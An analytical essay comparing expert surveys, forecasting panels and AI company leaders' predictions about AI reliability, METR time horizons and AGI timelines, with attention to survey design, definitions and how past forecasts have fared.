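For its March 2025 report, AAAI surveyed AI researchers on whether they expected the problems of factuality and trustworthiness to be solved soon. Around 60% of those who answered did not. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked for forecasts of the longest software task that AI models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert expected that length to more than double in about eight months. Both groups could be right, because a model can complete much longer programming tasks and still state many falsehoods.

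### Who answered the AAAI survey

Of the AAAI survey's 475 respondents, 67% named a university or similar institution as their main affiliation and 19%, or about 90 people, worked in corporate research. About 20% were students. By region, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the AAAI report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The survey answers therefore predate GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and every model released in 2026.

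Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and the report doesn't give the number who chose factuality and trustworthiness. Slightly more than 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the topic of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If the share for factuality and trustworthiness was between 31% and 55%, roughly 150 to 260 people answered. The lower end seems more likely, because most of the percentages in the chapter on agents fit a total of 167 respondents, and most of those in the chapter on ethics and safety fit a total of 160.

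The respondents were not a random sample. If they had been, 150 answers would give a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and 60% would still indicate a majority. More than 75% of those who answered said that factuality and trustworthiness were relevant to their own research. People who work on a problem know its difficulties best, but they may also be slow to believe that someone is about to solve it. AAAI warns about self-selection in the chapter on embodied AI, and the same caution applies here. The claim in the factuality chapter's headline that "most scientists" are pessimistic goes well beyond what a few hundred volunteers can show.

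Some of the remaining 40% probably had no firm opinion. On two questions about testing AI systems, 17% and 25% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. If a similar share did so on factuality, only about 15% to 23% expected a solution soon. We might expect more doubt about trustworthiness, which includes understandability, robustness and respect for human values as well as factuality, but we can't tell because the report gives a single figure of "around 60%" for both.

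### What "soon" and "solved" could mean

The AAAI question gave no date, so respondents had to decide what counted as soon. Ord once estimated that each additional nine of reliability would take about two years. At that rate, improving from 90% to 99.9% would take about four years. A researcher who accepted this estimate could have answered either way, depending on whether four years seemed soon.

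The question also did not say how rare false statements had to become. If "solved" means getting fewer than 5% of SimpleQA questions wrong, GPT-5-thinking with web search had already met that standard, while the best of the four models tested without search in February 2026 still got 28% wrong. A system that made one error in a million answers would still fail a standard that allowed no false statements.

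Of the respondents, 59% called trustworthiness ill-defined as currently formulated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them had to have both called trustworthiness ill-defined and doubted that anyone would solve the problems soon. Some of that doubt may have been about the question itself, since it is hard to predict when researchers will reach an ill-defined goal.

The written comments support this reading. One suggestion was that researchers should focus on risk and mitigation instead of "solving" factuality and trustworthiness. Another was that a system is trustworthy only in relation to a particular field and to the aims of an organisation and its users, which is close to the reliability engineers' requirement for stated conditions. Someone with these views might expect error rates to fall tenfold in two years and still disagree that a solution was near. The 60%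 therefore shows that most respondents expected the problem to persist in some form, but not how large they expected it to be.

### What respondents thought would help

Respondents also rated possible ways to improve factuality. They rated research on new neural-network architectures, meaning different basic designs for the models, highest, with 73% calling it important or very important. But 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools, which work with existing models, so at least 43% rated both approaches as important. The support for new architectures does not necessarily mean that researchers consider today's architecture incapable of being factual, because they can want work on new designs without thinking that progress depends on them.

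For trustworthiness, 77% of respondents considered new architectures important, 70% wanted models to describe their reasoning, and 61% favoured replacing neural networks with models that people can understand. Only 24% thought it important to give AI systems humanlike personalities.

Respondents were also asked which properties a process must have to count as reasoning. This comes closer to asking whether intelligence requires reliability. Only 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness, while 77.5% said the process must be able to incorporate knowledge. Most respondents on this topic therefore thought a system could reason and still make mistakes. However, guaranteed correctness is a much stricter requirement than failing as rarely as a competent person, so these answers don't contradict the argument that AGI needs human-level reliability. The panel members who led the chapter thought guarantees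 were needed most for agents that act autonomously, and Rabanser and colleagues take a similar view.

The survey also covered the economic version of the argument, that AI will not transform work until it is reliable. Asked whether organisations would be reluctant to deploy AI systems without more compelling ways to evaluate them, 58% of respondents agreed and about 17% disagreed. In another answer, 75% said that a lack of rigorous evaluation was holding back AI research. The panel noted a possible mismatch between these results and suggested that companies might be rushing systems into use without adequate tests. If so, poor evidence of reliability doesn't always prevent deployment, although it may make deployment more dangerous.

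### Doubts about scaling

In the survey's best-known result, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The headline mentions only language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general.

The question didn't ask when AGI would arrive. Scaling means using more computing power, more data and larger models, so a respondent could expect scaling to fail and a new method to succeed within five years. It is also unclear which later advances count as scaling. If a company reached AGI with a training technique invented in 2026, the 76% would not have been wrong, even if it happened earlier than they expected.

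Together, this answer and the one about factuality don't show that researchers doubt scaling because they think it won't make models reliable. Neither question asked whether AGI needs reliability. If everyone had answered both questions, at least 36% would have been doubtful on both. But respondents chose their topics, so the overlap is uncertain, and the reasons for their doubts are unknown.

Other answers suggest different reasons for rejecting scaling. Among those who answered questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would need to come from symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes AAAI members as rejecting the idea that neural networks alone would be enough. Symbolic methods can make reasoning more dependable, so this objection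 to scaling overlaps with concerns about reliability. But 75% of the self-selected respondents on embodied AI considered embodiment important for the future of AI research. Someone who believes that intelligence needs a body could reject scaling for a reason that has little to do with error rates.

When asked to choose between two research priorities, about 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This is a preference about what researchers should do, and someone can hold it and still believe that an unreliable system could be an AGI.

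The same caution applies to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, in which 79% of respondents on that topic thought the current perception of AI's capabilities did not match reality. The chapter interprets this as a belief that people overestimate AI, and its other questions about countering hype encouraged that reading. But someone who thought the public underestimated AI would have given the same answer.

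### An older question about 2040

Before the AAAI survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reported a 2023 canvass that asked experts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that someone had achieved AGI. Of those who responded, 45% called this likely, 49% called it unlikely and 6% were unsure.

The canvass can't separate doubts about what AI would be able to do from doubts about whether scientists would agree to call it AGI. Suppose that in 2039 a system could do nearly every kind of desk work but made a serious mistake in one job out of a hundred. Scientists who include reliability in the definition would deny that it was an AGI, and others would accept it. A respondent who expected this could have answered "unlikely" because of the disagreement. The answers also date from 2023, before agents that complete long tasks came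 into wide use, so they are mainly of historical interest.

### Whether researchers have changed their minds

AAAI returned to the subject in a video discussion that AIhub posted on 14 July 2026. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists the topics, including "why preventing false outputs from large language models remains AI's toughest problem". The panellists were Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, Kush Varshney of IBM and Henry Kautz, who had led the 2025 report's chapter on factuality. The description follows the report's themes and announces no new survey, so it gives no reason to think that AAAI has revised its assessment.

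The opinions in the factuality video may also predate July 2026. UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) announced an AAAI webinar for 16 June 2025, and in December AIhub posted a video of an AAAI discussion on AGI with the same three speakers. If the webinar and the discussion were the same event, the video appeared six months after it took place. A similar delay would mean the factuality discussion took place in early 2026.

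The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides some evidence of how much experts' opinions changed over this period, although it surveyed different people and asked about AI's importance. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how much impact AI would have by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while that of superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the panelists, including members of the public, stayed within one point of their first answer.

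These changes are small, given that the time horizons METR measured grew several times longer over the same nine months. If AAAI's respondents revised their opinions as slowly, most of them would still doubt that a solution to factuality was close. But impact by 2040 depends on many things besides how fast models improve, and people might revise their opinions about hallucinations more directly in response to models that hallucinate less.

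### Forecasts of the 80% horizon

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel came closest to asking for a dated forecast of reliability. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists estimated the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Panelists also estimated when a model would achieve 80% success on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

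The table gives the median answers and the doubling times they imply. The last column assumes that each group's forecast for the end of 2026 is correct and that the horizon reaches eight hours at the end of the year named.

| Group | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Even odds of 8 hours by | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 39 months |
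| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 93 months |

The median forecasts for 2026 are close to METR's original trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months, and imply slower growth than the four-month doubling of recent years. All three groups expected a sharp slowdown after 2026. The experts' medians imply that horizons would take eight months to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, but four years to grow from 3.4 to eight hours, a similar proportional increase.

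Medians can exaggerate such a change, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Some panelists may also have expected progress to stall, and others may have doubted that METR could still measure such long horizons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts. Many experts may therefore have expected the eight-hour mark much earlier or much later than the median year of 2030.

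### How the forecasts are faring

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was double the record when the survey opened less than three weeks earlier. It already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was about 10% short of the experts' median. If the horizon doubled every four months, models would close that gap in about two weeks.

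The forecasts therefore look too low. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after 8 May, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of 2026. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would reach nearly seven hours, about twice the expert median. The experts' forecast could be accurate only if progress on these tasks had almost stopped in May. The horizon would reach eight hours in October 2026 at the faster rate and in February 2027 at the slower one, both earlier than even the superforecasters' date.

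These dates come from a trend, and measurements may not confirm them. METR got no robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and a horizon measured on the new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November might not be comparable with the one that panelists were forecasting. METR also corrected 50% horizons by up to 20% in March, and a correction that large to an 80% horizon would be twice the gap between Mythos Preview and the experts' median.

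One forecast in mathematics also looks slow. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematicians accept the proof, AI will have reached this milestone 14 years before the panel's date. The forecast allowed for an early solution, so this would not refute it, but it would be a reason to suspect that the experts underestimate progress on problems with checkable answers. Murphy and colleagues also note that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

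A forecast about much longer tasks is holding up better. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that 80% reliability on one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) by the start of 2028 "seems unlikely". In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and the horizon would have had to double every 3.3 months to reach one month in time. From Mythos Preview's result in May 2026, it had to double every 3.4 months, so progress since the forecast has been slightly faster than required. But if the horizon doubles every four months from that result, it will reach one month in the spring of 2028, just too late. The outcome is uncertain because small errors in METR's estimates could move the projected date to either side of the deadline.

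### What an eight-hour horizon would leave unsolved

An agent with an 80% horizon of eight hours would still fail about one in five tasks of that length. Its 99% horizon would be about 22 minutes if the constant failure rate model held, and about two minutes on the logistic curve that fits Claude Opus 4.5. Both 99% figures are extrapolations, but with gaps this large, a panelist could expect models to do eight-hour tasks by 2028 and still agree with AAAI's respondents that the models' errors would remain a problem.

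The forecasts also cover the kind of work in which models have improved most easily. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply to tasks where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability tests, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. If progress on checkable tasks doesn't carry over, a correct forecast of METR's horizon would be of little help in predicting reliability in the rest of office work.

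The choice of tasks can change the forecast date by years. Naam estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's own research work, so agents would need 4.9 doublings to reach eight hours. They would get there in mid-2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in the second half of 2029 if it doubled every seven. Naam also found that this horizon has grown slowly in recent times, which would push the date back further. The panel's dates of 2028 and 2030, which look late for METR's tasks, could therefore be about right or even early for work inside a company.

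## When researchers and companies expect general intelligence

In August 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *TIME* that before the end of the year his company would have a system he would consider AGI, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). That spring, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had given 2050 as the year when most of their fellow panelists would agree that AI had met a detailed standard. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because Altman was predicting his own opinion of a product.

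### Forecasts from outside the companies

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed researchers from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round, which researchers answered in December 2024 but which was published only in September 2026. Their combined forecast gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The 2024 survey's date for the automation of every occupation is 2098.

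The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, experts put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances for those years fall to roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, and the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047 assuming it happens.

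Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise predictions, are much earlier. In July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 participants for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To count, a system must assemble a model car, average about 90% on exam and programming questions, and pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to tell it from a person. Another Metaculus question with easier tests had a median of August 2028.

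Some forecasters prefer a milestone that is easier to recognise than AGI. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder", which could replace the programmers at an AI company. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, expected this in 2028. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares his forecast with one from the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, made nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last was simply "AGI 2027", and the report does not define AGI.

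From 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and only 3.9% considered it impossible. Even if the sample were random, the first figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. OpenAI published its 722 mathematics manuscripts on the sixth day of the poll, which may have influenced some later answers.

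| Forecast | Who answered | What has to happen | Reliability this implies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | At least human level on every task, with no checker | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | At least human level in every job | 50% by 2098 |
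| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, April–May 2026 | Experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | Few errors where good professionals make few, but possible failure on a tenth of tasks | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Same | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | A system passes a fixed set of tests | About one nine on the written tests | October 2032 |
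| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI can replace an AI company's programmers | Enough to do without human programmers | 2028 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Human level on some tasks, with no stated error rate | 22% say it exists |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | Benaich | "AGI" | None stated | 2027 |

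### What company leaders have predicted

Several of the best-known statements by company leaders do not forecast AGI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, as saying that the "singularity" has already begun. The term refers to the point at which technology changes too fast for people to foresee what follows. Neither man gave a deadline or named a measurement that could prove him wrong.

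| Speaker | Date | Statement | What it commits the speaker to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | An earliest plausible date |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Spring 2026 | "We are going to have AGI within the next couple years" | Broad but uneven ability at computer work by about 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | No date or test |
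| Elon Musk, xAI | July 2026 | "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." | No date or test |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | OpenAI will have a system he considers AGI before the end of 2026 | His own later judgment |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" | AI is helping to build better AI |
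| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | All human cognitive abilities by 2028 or 2029 |

OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting that target would not by itself mean that OpenAI had built AGI, because such a system could transform the company's work and still be useless to a hospital or a law firm.

R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying he was "70 to 80% there". Mark Chen, who leads the company's research, later put progress at about 80%, but Infobae points out that there is no agreed scale for measuring this. Even an accurate percentage would not give a date. Suppose AGI required five nines of reliability and each nine took equal work, as Karpathy recalls from self-driving cars. A system with four nines would be 80% of the way there, but at Tesla's pace the last nine would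 still take 20 to 30 months.

### How much the definitions explain

Brockman and Hassabis gave similar dates for different systems. Brockman said that his AGI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, but would still be "jagged". Hassabis requires consistent performance on all cognitive tasks. A model that sometimes failed elementary questions could therefore meet Brockman's definition but not Hassabis's. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, used a still looser definition when he said that AGI already existed. His example was an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

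Loose definitions explain many of the claims that AGI exists or is months away, and probably some of the 22% in the Cybernews poll. They don't explain the whole gap between forecasts, because Hassabis uses one of the strictest definitions and his predicted date is still about two decades earlier than the panel's.

Stricter definitions don't always lead to later dates. The date for HLMI is eight years earlier than the date for the panel's AGI, even though only HLMI includes physical work. This may be partly because HLMI only has to be feasible, while the panel's AGI has to be on sale at a limited price. The panel's report also has a second version of its standard in a footnote, which describes AI that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. An expert who had that version in mind would presumably choose a later year.

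Ord originally estimated that each added nine of reliability takes two years. On the steeper curve that fits Claude Opus 4.5's two time horizons, each nine takes 5.7 doublings, or about three years and four months if horizons double every seven months. By these rough estimates, someone who requires 99.99% reliability for general intelligence would expect it six to ten years later than someone who accepts 90%. The gap would be shorter if horizons kept doubling every four months.

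These extrapolations come from software tasks and could be badly wrong for other work, but they suggest that a higher standard of reliability cannot by itself delay AGI from 2029 to 2050. If each additional nine of reliability takes three years and four months, those 21 years would add more than six nines. A system that started at 90% would then fail about once in ten million attempts, much less often than people fail at routine work. Anyone who expects AGI around 2050 must therefore also expect progress to slow, or think that current systems lack abilities that will take a long time to develop.

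### Whether reliability will follow from better models

The panel's forecasts of time horizons suggest that many experts expect a slowdown, but Brockman expects the opposite. He told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI."

Most researchers in the available surveys disagree with him about the method. Three quarters of those who answered AAAI's question on scaling doubted that scaling would produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be enough.

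A researcher can think that AGI needs a breakthrough and expect that breakthrough soon. Of the 103 respondents in the Cybernews poll, 68 said that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 said that it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 gave both answers. If nobody who thought AGI already existed also said it needed a breakthrough, everyone who gave both answers was among the 45 who expected AGI in the next five years. Similarly, Hassabis thinks that more data and computing power won't fix inconsistency, but he still expects AGI by 2029.

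None of these surveys asked the same people both when they expected AGI and how fast they expected failure rates to fall, so they can't show how much of the disagreement about dates comes from disagreement about reliability. The panel comes closest because it collected forecasts of both AGI and the 80% horizon, but its published medians don't show whether the members who expected the horizon to grow slowly also gave the latest dates for AGI.

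### Unreleased models and commercial interest

Company leaders see models before the public does. During its interview with Altman, *TIME* watched 16 OpenAI agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem and assemble a possible proof. Altman said he hoped that Astra, then unreleased, would be the company's first model able to invent new things in an important way, an ability he considers especially close to AGI. An outside researcher surveyed that month could not have considered such a demonstration.

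The advantage didn't last long, because OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September. A lead of weeks or months can explain a difference of about a year in people's forecasts, especially if insiders can see that progress is speeding up, but it can't easily explain a difference of two decades. Inside information can also give insiders reason to be cautious, since OpenAI's records show how often its research agents fail or need help.

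Companies also need investors and customers to believe that AGI is near. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said in a news agency article published by Fortune (2025) that businesses had made large investments which "have to pay off". He also suggested there that even warnings about danger can serve as advertising, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for others presents itself as the only safe operator. Marcus has called the investment "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close.

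Kersting's explanation gives outsiders a reason to discount what executives say, but it doesn't show that the executives are wrong. It also fits some of the evidence poorly. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now works for a non-profit, yet his date for the automated coder is as early as many executives' dates for AGI. Hassabis put AGI five to eight years away in February 2026 and two to three years away in October. His commercial interest was much the same both times, so something else must have changed his mind, or at least what he was willing to say. Critics can have interests too, since a researcher whose approach competes with large language models would gain if those models reached a limit.

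For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Some worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others at universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI could cause explosive growth by improving itself. The company researchers may have seen better evidence, their jobs may have made them more optimistic, or people who already expected rapid progress may have been more likely to join those companies. The difference between the groups is consistent with all three explanations. Interviews with staff before they joined and after they left would be more informative.

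### Who answers the surveys

Staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' sample, because the project recruited people who had published in 2023 at five top conferences or in one journal, where those companies have published less and less. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (about 10%). After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

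If the survey missed researchers at the leading companies, adding them would make the median forecast only somewhat earlier. Suppose they make up a tenth of the field, the survey missed all of them, and every one would have given an earlier date than everyone else. Adding them would move the median to the date now at the 44th percentile. That date would be close to Altman's only if a large share of the other researchers already agreed with him. The exact effect would differ because AI Impacts combines whole probability forecasts instead of taking the median of single dates.

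A separate problem is that 90% of the invited researchers did not answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. That bias would make the dates too early, while the absence of company staff would make them too late, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, thinks critics underestimate the survey's credibility. In *FAQ*, she blames misunderstandings of the method and, in part, the terse description she and her colleagues gave of an earlier round.

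The forecasts may differ more because of when they were made than because of who made them. AI Impacts' respondents had not seen any model released in 2025 or 2026. Their date for HLMI became five years earlier in the 14 months between the third and fourth rounds. If it has kept moving at that rate, it would now be about 2034. Two rounds are a weak basis for a trend, but they show how comparing a company's latest statement with an old survey can exaggerate how much companies and researchers disagree. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast is only a few months old, so its age can't explain much of its difference from the companies' forecasts.

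### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts' own survey has the clearest example of how wording can change a forecast. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should be possible no later than HLMI, yet the combined forecast puts it 56 years later. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. In the 2023 round, reported by Grace and colleagues, the forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a gap of 69 years.

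Reliability might be part of the explanation. Respondents may have thought of a "task" as something short and well defined that a machine can often do successfully, while "occupation" may have made them think of rare emergencies, responsibility for mistakes, and hundreds of tasks in a row, over which small error rates add up. Neither question mentions error rates, though, so this is a guess.

Researchers' forecasts may also depend on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has, for example, a 50% chance of happening, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both, but few people have worked out a full probability curve for something as uncertain as HLMI.

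Researchers must then turn a few numbers from each person into a single date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how they fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgment. For example, if one person is certain that HLMI will exist by 2040, another gives it a 40% chance and a third gives it 5%, the average probability is 48%, which puts the date for even odds close to 2040. The median is 40%, which implies a later date. Neither method is wrong, but reports often give the year without explaining the calculation.

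The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids some of these problems, but its forecasts can be later than the dates when panelists expect AGI. Because there may never be an objective test for AGI, panelists predict when the panel will say that it has arrived. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks that most colleagues won't accept it until 2045 should answer 2045. Such a delay is quite likely for a system that does excellent work on average but occasionally fails badly, because people will disagree about how much the failures matter.

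Answers to questions of this kind are also easy to misreport. In its first report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented one result as if experts saw a 23% chance of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* records the correction, made after a critic writing as titotal objected. The average expert had in fact predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched this scenario. An expert could be sure that the scenario would not happen and still expect some panelists to choose it.

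### How company forecasts have turned out

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it after 12 months. Those deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure doesn't establish that even Anthropic, which sells coding agents, had reached 90% eight months after the first deadline, and Amodei had not limited his forecast to Anthropic.

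As worded, the 90% prediction was wrong or at least much too early. But Claude had written only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, so a sceptic who expected little change would have been much further off about that company. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of reliability, because AI can write 90% of a program while making mistakes that would be unacceptable if people weren't checking every line.

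Amodei's remark that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 is harder to score because it gave a possible date but no probability. It will not be false if 2026 ends without such a system. Barfield quotes the remark in a March 2025 AFP report as an example of growing hype, but in the original sentence, from an October 2024 essay, Amodei added that it could also take much longer.

OpenAI did better with a narrower goal. In October 2025 it set a target of September 2026 for an "automated research intern", and in September 2026 it announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI defined the goal and judged the result itself, and people intervened so often that the intern was far from independent. Still, the company predicted the timing of a substantial advance almost a year ahead. This makes its March 2028 target for an automated researcher more credible than a first attempt would be, though that goal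 requires much more autonomy.

Altman's prediction for 2026 has a clear deadline but no independent judge, so he could fulfil it by announcing AGI in December even if other people disagreed. Benaich's scoring procedure is better because his report grades its predictions every year. According to Lee, the latest edition rated two of the previous year's ten predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong, counting a prediction as correct only if all its conditions were met. But strict grading won't help with "AGI 2027" unless Benaich says what would make it correct.

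### How researchers' forecasts have turned out

Researchers have tended to underestimate progress on tests that a program can score. The experts' forecast for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 already looked too low before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute has itself reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

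AI Impacts' forecasts of HLMI have also moved in one direction, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and 2042. If forecasters use the available evidence well, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates would suggest that they react too slowly. But three revisions are too few to show this, because they would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance. The participants also changed between rounds, so some of the movement may reflect who answered.

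These revisions also don't prove that 2042 is too late. Researchers may have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and still be right about how long it will take to make AI dependable in medicine or management. The 2023 survey put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%. If HLMI has not arrived by then, the forecast will have passed only a weak test, because a 10% chance already meant that it probably wouldn't.
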